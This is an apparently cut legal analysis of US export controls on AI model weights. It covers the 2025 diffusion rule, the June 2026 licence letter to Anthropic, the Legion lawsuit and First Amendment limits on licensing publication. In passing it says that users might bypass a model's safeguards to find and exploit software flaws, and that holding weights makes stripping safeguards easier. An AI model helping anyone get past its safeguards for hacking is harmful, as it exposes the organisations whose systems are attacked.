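To see the case for "technology", suppose the economist turns her house-price formula into a program that reads its three numbers from a separate file. Someone who has only the program can't price a house. The numbers are information that the program needs in order to operate, and a table is one of the forms that "technology" can take. A language model's weights are necessary in the same way. (The word "models" in the definition doesn't settle anything, because it comes between "diagrams" and "formulae" and probably doesn't refer to AI.)

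The objection to classifying weights as "technology" is that people normally use technology to make or run something else, as an engineer uses a blueprint. Weights are most of the model itself rather than instructions for running it. Similarly, a spell checker needs its word list, and a company selling one abroad would probably classify the program and the list together as software.

An essay in the Harvard Law Review concludes that access to weights is probably a release of "technology", citing Rozenshtein's description of weights as "the actual technology item itself". That description has the same problem, because if the weights are the item itself, it is hard to call them information for operating it.

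The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives some official support for calling weights software, since it describes AI models as "software programs that comprise a series of mathematical operations". However, that description is of whole models, not weights alone. The economist's file contains the number 3,000 but no instruction to multiply anything by it, so the file alone is not a sequence of instructions.

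A supporter of the software label could point to the words about conversion. The economist could write her three numbers directly into the program, and a compiler would then include them in the object code. A developer could in principle do the same with billions of weights, and some file formats for AI models already store the calculations along with the numbers. The same weights might then, awkwardly, be "technology" in one file and part of a program in another. But developers usually post weights together with the code that loads them, and an official could reasonably classify the whole download as software.

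Even if weights counted as software, they would not be object code, because no compiler produces them. They would not be source code either, because the regulations define that as "a convenient expression of one or more processes" that a programming system can make executable, and 70 billion unlabelled numbers are not a convenient expression of any process.

The definitions also include a "library", a collection of technical information that a system can refer to to improve its performance. This resembles the Center for Democracy and Technology's comparison of weights to a complex database. But the definition doesn't specify whether a library is software or "technology", so it doesn't help much to classify weights.

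If weights are neither technology nor software, they might be a commodity, the category that covers any article, material or supply the other two leave out. A publisher could not then use the exclusion for published technology and software. But a file that anyone can email might not be an "article, material, or supply", in which case the EAR would not cover it.

"Technology" seems the best label for a bare weights file, because its definition covers information in any form and doesn't require instructions. "Software" is at least as good a label for a download that includes the code needed to run the model.

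### What the label changes

Whether weights count as "technology" or software makes little difference for an open-weight release, because the exclusion for published material covers both. The classification matters more for weights that a company does not publish.

Suppose a company in Seattle gives an engineer who is an Indian citizen a copy of its unpublished weights. If the weights are "technology", this is probably a deemed export to India, and the company needs a licence if sending the weights to India requires one. If they are software, it is not a deemed export, because the deemed export rule covers only "technology" and source code.

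People learn as little from reading weights as from reading object code, which the rule excludes, so classifying weights as "technology" would put them under a rule whose purpose fits them poorly. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 explanation by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, because it may not reveal the underlying "technology". An engineer could scroll through weights all day without learning how the model works. But if she left with a copy, she could run the model, which is what would worry the government.

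The encryption rules exempt published object code only if the matching source code is also public. BIS could not copy that condition for weights, because weights have no source code. The nearest equivalent would be the training code and data, but many developers who publish weights don't publish the data.

The definition of "required" could also matter if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ever listed models by what they can do. Some controls cover only the "technology" or software "required" for a product's controlled performance, meaning the part "peculiarly responsible" for it. BIS gives the example of a product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Three production methods together reach 399 MHz, and two more bring the product to 400, so only those two are "required".

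Suppose a company takes a published model that is poor at breaking into computers and trains a small file of extra weights that makes the model very good at it. Under the same reasoning, the small file would be "required" but the original weights would not, which is sensible because the original weights are already public. This reasoning would be much harder to apply to a model that a company trained from scratch, because nobody could say which of its weights gave it that ability.

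### The January 2025 rule for closed models

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. The rule's entry for weights, 4E091, covered the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. "Parameters" meant any values a model learns in training. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting the training data did not.

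A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training takes about six operations for each weight and token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the weight should change. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the 10²⁶ threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold with a model of that size.

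The Bureau of Industry and Security called training computation a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. Developers decide how much to use before they start, so they would have known early whether the rule applied. The bureau admitted that better measures might appear, and observed that companies had found ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation. As such methods improved, a fixed threshold would have missed increasingly capable models.

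The bureau chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, and a rival can sometimes work them out. But a foreign government with both could do little without the weights, and could not train its own without thousands of advanced chips. Anyone with the weights could also remove the model's safeguards more easily.

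The rule required a licence to send these weights to any other country. The bureau planned to refuse applications by default, because weights are easy to copy and a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model. The bureau made an exception for companies based in 18 allied or friendly countries, such as Japan and Germany, if they met security conditions. The rule added no restrictions on selling access to a hosted model, so a company could serve customers in most of the world while keeping the weights at home.

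The rule also largely spared American AI companies the most disruptive consequence of classifying weights as "technology", the need for licences to share them with foreign employees. Its licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports to people who worked for companies based in the United States or one of the 18 countries, so the Seattle engineer could have worked with the weights without a licence.

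The rule also covered some models that foreign companies trained abroad. BIS treated the data centre as a "plant" and its chips as major components, so that weights trained on chips subject to US export rules became the plant's product. Officials therefore called models software, listed their weights as "technology" and treated some foreign weights as the product of a plant, all in the same document. Each description served a different purpose, but a developer challenging the classification could have quoted all three.

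### Why BIS left published weights out

BIS included two exemptions in the entry, one for published weights and one for closed models that were no better than published ones.

The first exclusion mostly repeated the general one for published items, but it also covered some unpublished work. A company could train a published model further and keep the result secret without bringing it under the control. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the extra training could use up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever was greater.

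The second exemption covered any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model worse than one they could download. Each release of a better open-weight model would therefore have exempted more closed models. The text didn't limit this to American releases, so a Chinese company could apparently have loosened the American control by publishing a good enough model.

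The bureau said it exempted published weights because it knew of no open model above the threshold and judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, governments could test models for themselves, and small companies had used open models to build some of the leading translation services.

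The bureau did not include free speech among these reasons. It presented the exemption as a balance of benefits and drawbacks that could change, and promised to keep monitoring the risks. NTIA had recommended the same approach in 2024. Officials would collect evidence about open models and the gap between open and closed models, then compare it with set thresholds to decide whether policy needed to change. A publisher therefore can't cite the 2025 rule as an admission that the First Amendment protects weights.

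### The end of the rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it had "stifled American innovation". That complaint was about the whole rule, which mostly covered chips, so it is weak evidence of how the new officials would classify weights.

The entry remained in the regulations after the announcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the rescission on the government's regulatory agenda, but in August 2026 the definitions still included "Model Weights", with a reference to 4E091. The Harvard Law Review essay, written that June, treated the entry as already gone. Whether it was still there made little practical difference because BIS was not enforcing the rule, though Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty during this period about whether parts of the rule were still valid.

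The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the rule through an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster confirms that this removed 4E091 and that the two main provisions BIS kept are about advanced chips. One is an exception for chip manufacturing, and the other extends US control over certain foreign-made chips to all destinations. The public can comment on the interim final rule until January 19, 2027.

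Without 4E091, unpublished weights probably count as EAR99. Items in that class usually need a licence only for embargoed countries and certain users and uses. BIS can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

### Three files under three sets of rules

In his 1996 order, President Clinton excluded encryption software from the category of "technology" as part of a policy of controlling it even after publication. BIS, by contrast, classified model weights as technology in its 2025 rule and did not control published weights.

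But the label did not decide the result in either case. In 1996 the Commerce Department still needed its separate rule treating encryption software like hardware. In 2025 BIS could have called published weights "technology" and still written an exception for them into the regulations.

Suppose a laboratory in Boston trains a language model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It posts a paper describing the training, along with the training program's source code and the weights, and lets anyone copy and redistribute all three. The table shows which of these postings would need a licence under the current rules, under the 2025 rule as BIS wrote it, and under a hypothetical order that copies section 1(c) of Clinton's order for weights. The third column assumes that the Commerce Department also puts the weights back on the control list and treats them like hardware, as it did with encryption software.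 The last row covers the same weights if the laboratory sends them only to a hospital in Brazil instead of publishing them.

| Item | Current rules | 2025 rule | Order copying section 1(c), with a matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper describing the training | No licence: published "technology" | No licence: published "technology" | No licence: published "technology" |
| Training code | No licence: published software | No licence: published software | No licence: published software |
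| Weights posted for download | Probably no licence: published, whether "technology" or software | No licence: exempt because published | Licence |
| Unpublished weights sent to Brazil | Probably no licence: EAR99 | Licence, which BIS would presume it should refuse | Licence |

The paper and the code remain free to publish whether weights count as technology, software or neither. In 1996, the White House justified treating encryption source code as a product on the grounds that a computer can easily convert it into a working program. That reasoning would not extend well to training code. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, turning code into the weights of an advanced model takes vast quantities of data, thousands of advanced chips and several months or more.

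A presidential order declaring that weights are not "technology" might have more effect without a matching rule than Clinton's order on encryption did. Encryption programs that were not "technology" were still software, so the exclusion for published material could still apply to them. Weights fit the definition of software less well, so the government could argue that the order had made them commodities by default and that publication no longer exempted them.

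The laboratory would reply that its weights are software. That could be awkward in a First Amendment case, where the laboratory would rather describe them as information than as part of a machine's instructions.

The hypothetical order would also loosen the control on deemed exports, which covers only "technology" and source code. If weights were neither, the laboratory could give them to any foreign employee in Boston. A government worried about foreign agents inside AI companies would need another rule to prevent that.

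### Whether the exemption for published weights makes sense

Critics of the exemption can cite the last two rows of the table to argue that controlling closed weights is pointless as long as companies remain free to publish them. Under the 2025 rule, the laboratory would have needed a licence to send its weights to one hospital in Brazil, and BIS would probably have refused. But the laboratory could have posted the same file for the whole world without a licence. A foreign military that could not buy or steal the weights could have downloaded them once a company published them.

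Khawam accepts part of this criticism. He writes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". People can get a published file without going through an exporter, but advanced chips are physical goods made by few companies, whose exports officials can block. The November 2026 rule is consistent with this view, since BIS tightened its controls on chips and dropped the entry for weights.

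The exemption undermines the control less than the table suggests, because few companies would give away a model that was expensive to train just to avoid applying for a licence. BIS described weights as among the most valuable and closely guarded parts of a model. A control on closed weights can therefore still prevent theft and private sales, provided that the best closed models stay well ahead of the open ones. If the gap becomes small, a foreign government that can't get a closed model loses very little.

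Those who want published material to stay free can cite the bureau's list of benefits and its view that controlling models already stored around the world would be ineffective. The encryption controls had the same weakness, since one group of volunteers with a scanner could make a program available to everyone abroad. A simple rule also has an advantage, because a student who finds a file on a public website can use and share it without investigating how many operations training it took.

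The Trump administration has so far taken a similar approach outside export law. Under an executive order of June 3, 2026, officials set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the review apparently doesn't cover open-weight models, which may mean the administration wants American companies to release more of them. But Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had told AI companies on August 4 that they were considering extending the review to open models.

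The case against controlling weights is very strong once they are public, because a licence requirement would then burden honest users and stop almost nobody else. It is weaker before a first release, when a licence requirement could still keep foreign users from getting a model far more dangerous than any they can already download. The bureau's 2025 judgment did not settle whether to control such a model, because it rested on open models being less powerful than closed ones.

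## What the export statutes allow: the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department can require a licence for an AI model even if no entry on its control list describes it. It did so on June 12, 2026, when it sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about two models. Anthropic was selling access to those models and had not published their weights, but the department could try to use the same powers against an open-weight release. The limits of those powers depend mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR.

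### From the letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two shared an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of cybersecurity partners.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company. News Times (2026), citing a copy of the letter that Bloomberg had seen, reported that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties for not complying. The government feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find and exploit security flaws in software.

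The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company shut both models down for everyone within hours. Anthropic agreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

Lutnick loosened the order in two steps. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his letter of June 26 let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted. On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick also confirmed the decision on X.

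*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes the last letter, which stated that a licence was "no longer required". Lutnick based the withdrawal partly on Anthropic's promises to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if the company broke those promises or circumstances changed. In less than three weeks, the government obtained commitments about future releases without writing a general rule or defending its authority in court.

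### The two powers in the letter

The Commerce Department has fairly regularly used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters usually concerned particular buyers, whereas the June 2026 letter covered every foreign national in the world. Lutnick cited two legal powers for it.

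The first power is in section 744.22 of the EAR, which deals with exports that could serve foreign military intelligence. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for specific exports of "any item subject to the EAR" if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This includes EAR99 items, so the bureau doesn't have to add an item to the Commerce Control List first.

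The rule names a handful of countries, but the letter covered every country, so it applied even to a software developer in Toronto who does not work for Russian military intelligence. The government's best reply is that the rule also covers "diversion", meaning that an item sent to one place ends up in another. This reply would be strong for a weights file, because someone in Toronto could send a copy to Moscow in minutes and nobody could get it back. It is weaker for a hosted model, because the company can monitor how customers use it and close an account.

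Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the bureau a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm knows of no precedent for using this rule to restrict every foreign person, regardless of country. The bureau also reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial.

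The second power comes from section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such list of countries. As set out in the U.S. Code, the section requires the president to run an interagency process, with a period for public comment, to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Commerce Secretary must then control those technologies, and may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

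On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask whether his department had followed this process and whether open-weight models that remained unrestricted had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

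Kessler is probably right about section 744.22, which does not mention such a review. Section 4817 is harder for him because it provides interim controls for technology that the agencies have identified. The government could reasonably argue that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for months of public comment, but that doesn't explain how the department could skip the identification as well.

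Section 744.22 lets the government act quickly by private letter but is tied to particular countries. Section 4817 could support a worldwide control but seems to require a process that did not take place. A court would have to decide whether the government can combine the two powers to impose a worldwide control quickly.

Critics also objected to how the government had acted. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, pointed out that the public learned of the order from Anthropic and that the government had singled out one company, as EFF also noted. Congress said in the Export Control Reform Act that the export control system must be "transparent, predictable, and timely". Congress also said that controls are generally less effective when foreign suppliers widely offer the same item. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese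 company Moonshot, could identify the same software flaws that had prompted the order.

But these statements of policy are hard to enforce, because in the same Act (U.S. Code, 2021) Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that officials acted completely outside their powers. The second kind of claim, which the Supreme Court likened to a Hail Mary pass in 2025, rarely succeeds.

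### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Act, like the EAR, treats sending an item abroad as an export. When someone in Toronto asks a hosted model a question, the server sends back an answer but the weights stay on the server, so it is not obvious that the company has exported anything except the answer.

The Commerce Department's past advice favours the critics. According to Mayer Brown, BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if the users don't receive the "technology" or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is some evidence of that, but legislators also write bills to remove doubts about powers an agency may already have.

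The Harvard Law Review essay expects the government to rely on distillation, in which someone collects a huge number of a model's answers and uses them to train another model. A foreign laboratory could obtain some of the model's abilities this way without its weights. The essay replies that giving object code to a foreigner does not count as a deemed export, even though people can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to source code. This is a good reply for foreigners inside the United States, but it doesn't help with customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export.

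Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that the model's answers could be exports. If a model explains how to build a controlled hacking tool, its answer may count as "technology", and the answer does leave the country. But this theory would not cover harmless answers, such as recipes, so the government would have to show that the company's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers while letting the others through.

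Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible on its face, because export law covers intangible information and BIS had used is-informed letters before. He was much more doubtful that this authority extended to every foreigner's use of a hosted model. Both judgments seem right, because the government had a recognised tool and a recognised kind of risk but had to stretch the meaning of "export" to cover a service.

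### Whether a letter could stop an open-weight release

The government could control a transfer of weights without a strained reading of the export statutes. If Anthropic emailed its weights to a company in Toronto, it would be sending the model itself, and the company could run its copy without asking Anthropic again. This is why Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. Giving the weights away would not avoid the controls, because the Act covers exports whether they result from a sale or a "voluntary decision".

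An open-weight release raises a further problem, because published "technology" and software are outside the EAR. Suppose a Boston laboratory announces that it will post a model's weights on Friday, then receives an is-informed letter from BIS on Thursday. BIS can send the letter because the weights are still unpublished and therefore subject to the EAR. The laboratory now needs a licence to email the file to a partner in Brazil.

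Whether it also needs one to post the file is less clear. The laboratory could argue as follows:

1. Uploading the file to a server in Boston sends nothing abroad.
2. Once the page is open to everyone, the weights are published and no longer subject to the EAR.
3. When someone in Brazil downloads them, the laboratory exports an item that the rules do not cover.

On this argument, the letter does not forbid the release. The laboratory could publish the file without permission, but it would have to keep it away from foreign servers and foreign staff until the page opened.

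The government would answer that nobody should be able to escape a licence requirement by doing what the requirement was meant to prevent. It could treat the posting and the first foreign download as one act, which began while the weights were still controlled. This makes sense as policy, since it would be strange if the government could stop private transfers but not worldwide publication. But under the regulation, control depends on whether an item is published, not on whether the publisher had permission. The government also wrote special exceptions for encryption software and gun files when it wanted to control them after publication, which suggests that publication otherwise ends its control.

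The laboratory therefore has the better reading of the current text, but it might not dare to rely on it. If it were wrong, it could face criminal penalties, and taking the page down would not undo the export. Speaking about companies that decline the government's voluntary review before a release, Kessler told the House committee that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A letter could make a developer hesitate even if a court would later find that the letter did not apply to publication.

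BIS could also remove the laboratory's argument by adding weights to the exceptions. The Act's definition of "technology" does not exclude published information, so the exclusion exists only in regulations that the bureau writes. The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act usually lets BIS change those regulations without inviting public comment, although the president must notify two congressional committees in advance. A letter on Thursday might not stop Friday's release, but a letter and an amended rule probably could, unless the Constitution or another part of the statute prevented it.

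### The exemption for informational materials

Congress has written one limit that BIS cannot amend. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the emergency statute behind the 1996 encryption order, does not let presidents restrict the import or export of information or informational materials. This limit is called the informational materials exemption, or the Berman Amendment. The 1988 version listed publications, films, phonograph records and similar items, according to Justia's *1996 US Code* (1996). In 1994 Congress broadened it to cover information in any format and by any means of transmission, and the current U.S. Code text mentions compact disks, artworks and news feeds.

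Congress wrote this exemption into the Export Control Reform Act twice, so the Harvard Law Review essay is mistaken in describing it as a limit that the export rules lack. Section 4813(b) bars the government from using the Act to control any item the exemption protects. The bar's only stated exception concerns humanitarian donations. Section 4817 separately forbids the Commerce Secretary to apply that section's emerging-technology controls to anything the exemption protects. If weights are informational materials, neither an is-informed letter nor a new listing under the Act can require a licence to export them.

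According to PolicyRisk, the exemption does not cover exports controlled under two sections of the 1979 export law. For one of those sections, this exception applies only where the control serves nonproliferation or antiterrorism policy. The exemption also does not cover acts that the espionage laws prohibit.

The exception for the 1979 law defeated Bernstein's claim under the exemption in 1997. Junger also raised the exemption in Ohio, but Judge Gwin held that the court had no jurisdiction to review the claim, so he did not decide whether an encryption program was informational material.

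In 2018 Congress repealed both sections of the 1979 law but left the references to them in the exemption. A publisher of weights could argue that the government cannot control a new item under a repealed section, so the exception that defeated Bernstein no longer applies.

If this argument were taken literally, the government could not control exports of "technology" at all, because export law defines technology as information. A company could send the plans for a jet engine to any foreign military and call them informational materials. Congress is very unlikely to have intended that in a law that tells the president to strengthen those controls. A court would almost certainly look for a narrower reading, and at least two are available.

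A court could read the references to the old controls as pointing to the national security controls that replaced them in 2018. A control on weights would then probably fall outside the exemption, as the encryption control did. Or the court could decide that the exemption protects material for the general public, like the films and records on the original list, but not a company's private know-how. That reading would keep the controls on jet engine plans but might protect an open-weight release. The first reading is closer to how judges have treated the exemption in encryption cases, while the second gives more effect to Congress's decision to repeat the exemption in the new Act.

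A publisher would still have to show that weights are informational. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., blocked the government's ban on new downloads of the video app TikTok, partly because the ban would restrict the informational materials that people shared on it. Under that decision, the exemption can limit controls on software as well as on books. But the judge was protecting videos that people made for each other to watch, and the government would reply that weights mainly make a computer do something.

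Weights may nevertheless have a better claim to the informational materials exemption than a hosted model's answers. The Treasury Department, which administers sanctions under the emergency statute, applies the exemption to informational materials that already exist. A weights file is complete before anyone downloads it, whereas an answer usually doesn't exist until a customer asks a question. Because weights are a finished file that changes hands, they are easier both to treat as an export and to describe as informational material.

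### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, the company that lost access to Fable 5, sued on June 23, 2026, in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., giving the court a chance to consider some of these questions. The Next Web reported that Legion's development team included Canadians working from Canada, and that Anthropic was not a party to the case. Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) adds that Legion wanted the court to restore its access during the case.

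According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion's complaint argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that it also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a hosted model. Even if that is true, it would not defeat the letter, because section 744.22 covers items without a listing. Legion also revived Junger's argument about informational materials, but had to apply it to a hosted model, where it is weaker than for a published file.

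The suit was still pending when the government withdrew the licence requirement on June 30. No ruling in it is known as of December 2026. Courts normally dismiss a case when there is nothing left for them to remedy, and the government has since dropped the order that Legion asked the judge to cancel. Legion could reply that Lutnick reserved the right to impose it again. Unless a judge accepts that argument, the government's authority to issue such a letter will probably remain untested until it sends another one.

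## Whether a licence requirement for publishing weights would survive in court

Congress could remove the statutory doubts about the June order by expressly requiring licences for model weights, but the First Amendment question would remain. Suppose Congress requires a Commerce Department licence to publish the weights of any model that can independently break into more than half of a set of simulated company networks. A laboratory in Boston has a model that breaks into 60% of them and wants to put the weights online.

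The government has to prove almost nothing to defend a licence requirement unless weights are speech. In that case, it needs evidence that publishing weights is dangerous, and much more evidence if the court thinks the law targets the content of a model's output. A court could also strike the law down because of its licensing procedure, even if it fully accepted the danger.

### If weights are not speech

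If the judge agrees with Rozenshtein and with Trevino and Nikolich that weights are functional and publishing them is not expression, the law only has to pass the rational basis test. It passes if Congress could have had a sensible reason for it. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said this reason may be "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". The challenger has to disprove every reason Congress might have had.

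The laboratory would almost certainly lose. Even if it proved that an equally capable Chinese model was already online, the government could answer that Congress may deal with one part of a problem at a time.

The laboratory could still ask for a fair procedure. Mark (2025) argues in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that due process would require the government to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models. A developer with such an interest could probably demand notice and a hearing, but that would not require the government to prove that the harms it fears are real.

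The laboratory's users might do better, since a law can burden speech without regulating it directly. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The closure also stopped book sales, but the law applied to any building used for prostitution. Minnesota's special tax on paper and ink, by contrast, singled out newspapers. The licence law falls between the two, because it applies only to AI models, which people use to write, but targets the ones that are good at breaking into networks. A court that considered the law closer to the Minnesota tax would demand a stronger justification.

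### If weights are speech and the rule is content-neutral

The government would argue its law is content-neutral because the test measures whether a model breaks into a network. An examiner can record the result without reading anything the model wrote about politics, religion or anything else. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions, even on source code, which they consider far more expressive than weights.

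If the court agreed, it would apply intermediate scrutiny. Keeping hackers out of hospitals and power companies is clearly an important interest. But under *Turner*, the government would also have to show that the danger is real and that licensing would reduce it directly and materially.

The later history of *Turner* suggests how much evidence that takes. Congress had required cable companies to carry local television stations, fearing that many stations would otherwise fail. In 1994 the Supreme Court sent the case back because it could not tell whether the fear was justified. The parties spent 18 months gathering evidence, and the record grew to tens of thousands of pages. In 1997 the Court upheld the law by five votes to four. The majority asked only whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, not whether it had been right.

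*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is even more helpful to the government. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would effectively shut TikTok down in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It used intermediate scrutiny because the government's purpose, keeping China from collecting data on 170 million American users, was unrelated to the content of the videos. The government had not shown that China had already used the app this way, but the Court considered it enough that the government could reasonably infer that China might.

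So the government would not have to wait for someone to attack a hospital with a published model. It would need credible tests and testimony showing that such an attack was reasonable to expect. But the Court stressed that its TikTok decision was narrow, and the law in that case did not require anyone to get permission to publish.

The government would also have to show that the law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Corley lost partly because he had not suggested a narrower rule for his DVD program. The laboratory could suggest at least two:

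- **A waiting period.** The laboratory would give the model to software companies first and publish it 90 days later, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had the weights.
- **Limits on training data.** A developer would leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts related to biological threats before training small models. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, through as many as 10,000 further training steps.

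The data rule would not help much with hacking, since finding a security flaw takes largely the same skills as writing good software. Even in biology, the filtered models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt. The waiting period is a more serious alternative. The government could reply that many hospitals take longer than 90 days to update their computers, and that under intermediate scrutiny it does not have to choose the least restrictive rule. It would probably win this argument, provided it had looked at how quickly organisations fix their software.

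### If the rule is content-based

Michel Paradis argued in Lawfare for strict scrutiny because he considers a language model's weights pure speech. A court that rejected his theory could still apply strict scrutiny because of how officials test the models. Suppose Congress also requires a licence for any model that gives accurate instructions for growing a dangerous virus. An examiner would have to read the model's answers and judge what they say. Mark and Scher expect that safety rules about such text may well have to pass strict scrutiny, though they regard most safety testing as a check on conduct. The law's biology provision could therefore be content-based even if its hacking provision is content-neutral.

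Mark and Scher think the government could still win, and rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, a group of Americans wanted to teach two designated terrorist organisations, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, how to use international law and settle disputes peacefully. Federal law made this a crime. The Supreme Court applied a more demanding standard than intermediate scrutiny because whether the law applied depended on what the Americans taught, but it upheld the law. The government did not have to prove that either organisation was about to attack the United States.

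The case supports the claim that courts will accept predictions about national security even when the law restricts speech. It is less helpful on tailoring, because the Court relied on the fact that the teaching would go to known terrorist organisations and be done under their direction. The Boston laboratory would offer its model to everyone, and most people have no interest in viruses.

*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is a more typical example of strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because the state could show that such games correlated with aggression but not that they directly caused it. California had also done nothing about violent cartoons, which made the Court doubt that the state was pursuing the interest it claimed.

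The laboratory would argue that the licence law has a similar gap if Americans can download an equally dangerous model from China. The comparison is imperfect, because California could have restricted cartoons and chose not to, whereas Congress cannot license what a company publishes in Beijing. The gap therefore does little to show a hidden motive, but it is still good evidence that refusing the laboratory a licence would not make anyone safer.

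Under strict scrutiny the government would also have to show that the waiting period and the limits on training data would not work. The laboratory would probably win unless the government could prove both that the model gave unusual help to someone making a weapon and that nothing comparable was available elsewhere.

### If the licence is a prior restraint

The prior restraint objection concerns the method of control, so it can apply in addition to intermediate or strict scrutiny. Even if the danger is real and the law is well targeted, the law may give an official too much power over what people publish.

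The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to Maryland's State Board of Censors. The state prosecuted him, though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Court reversed his conviction and held that he could challenge the licensing system even though he had never applied for a licence. The government later objected to Junger's challenge on the ground that he had not applied for one.

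The U.S. Supreme Court allowed film licensing but distrusted the censors who ran it. Because their job was to censor, Maryland's board was likely to care less about free expression than a court would. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case, but winning took time. In the one case for which the Supreme Court had dates, the first ruling took four months and the final one six. A cinema owner might show another film rather than wait.

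The Court therefore required short deadlines, a prompt decision by a judge and a burden of proof on the government. Judge Patel later found these safeguards missing from the encryption rules. Other licensing cases require clear standards. Neither Maryland's law nor today's export licensing would meet these requirements.

| Safeguard | Maryland's film law | Export licensing today | What a law on weights could provide |
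|---|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Films had to be "moral and proper" | Often a case-by-case judgment about national security and foreign policy | A public description of the test and a fixed pass mark |
| Short deadline | None for the board's first decision | 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president | A fixed number of days, after which the laboratory may publish unless the government has sued |
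| Prompt decision by a judge | No guarantee | Little ordinary court review of the department's decisions | A hearing and a ruling within weeks |
| Burden of proof | On the cinema owner | On the applicant, sometimes with a presumption of refusal | On the government, in court |

In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court held that 50 to 57 days was too long for a censor to take before going to court over a film. Testing a model properly might take about as long. However, *Freedman* allowed for different time limits in different industries, and suggested that cinemas could submit films well before the advertised opening. A developer could similarly submit a near-final version of its model while preparing the release, and officials could then check that the final version was not much more capable.

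### Whether the film cases apply to weights

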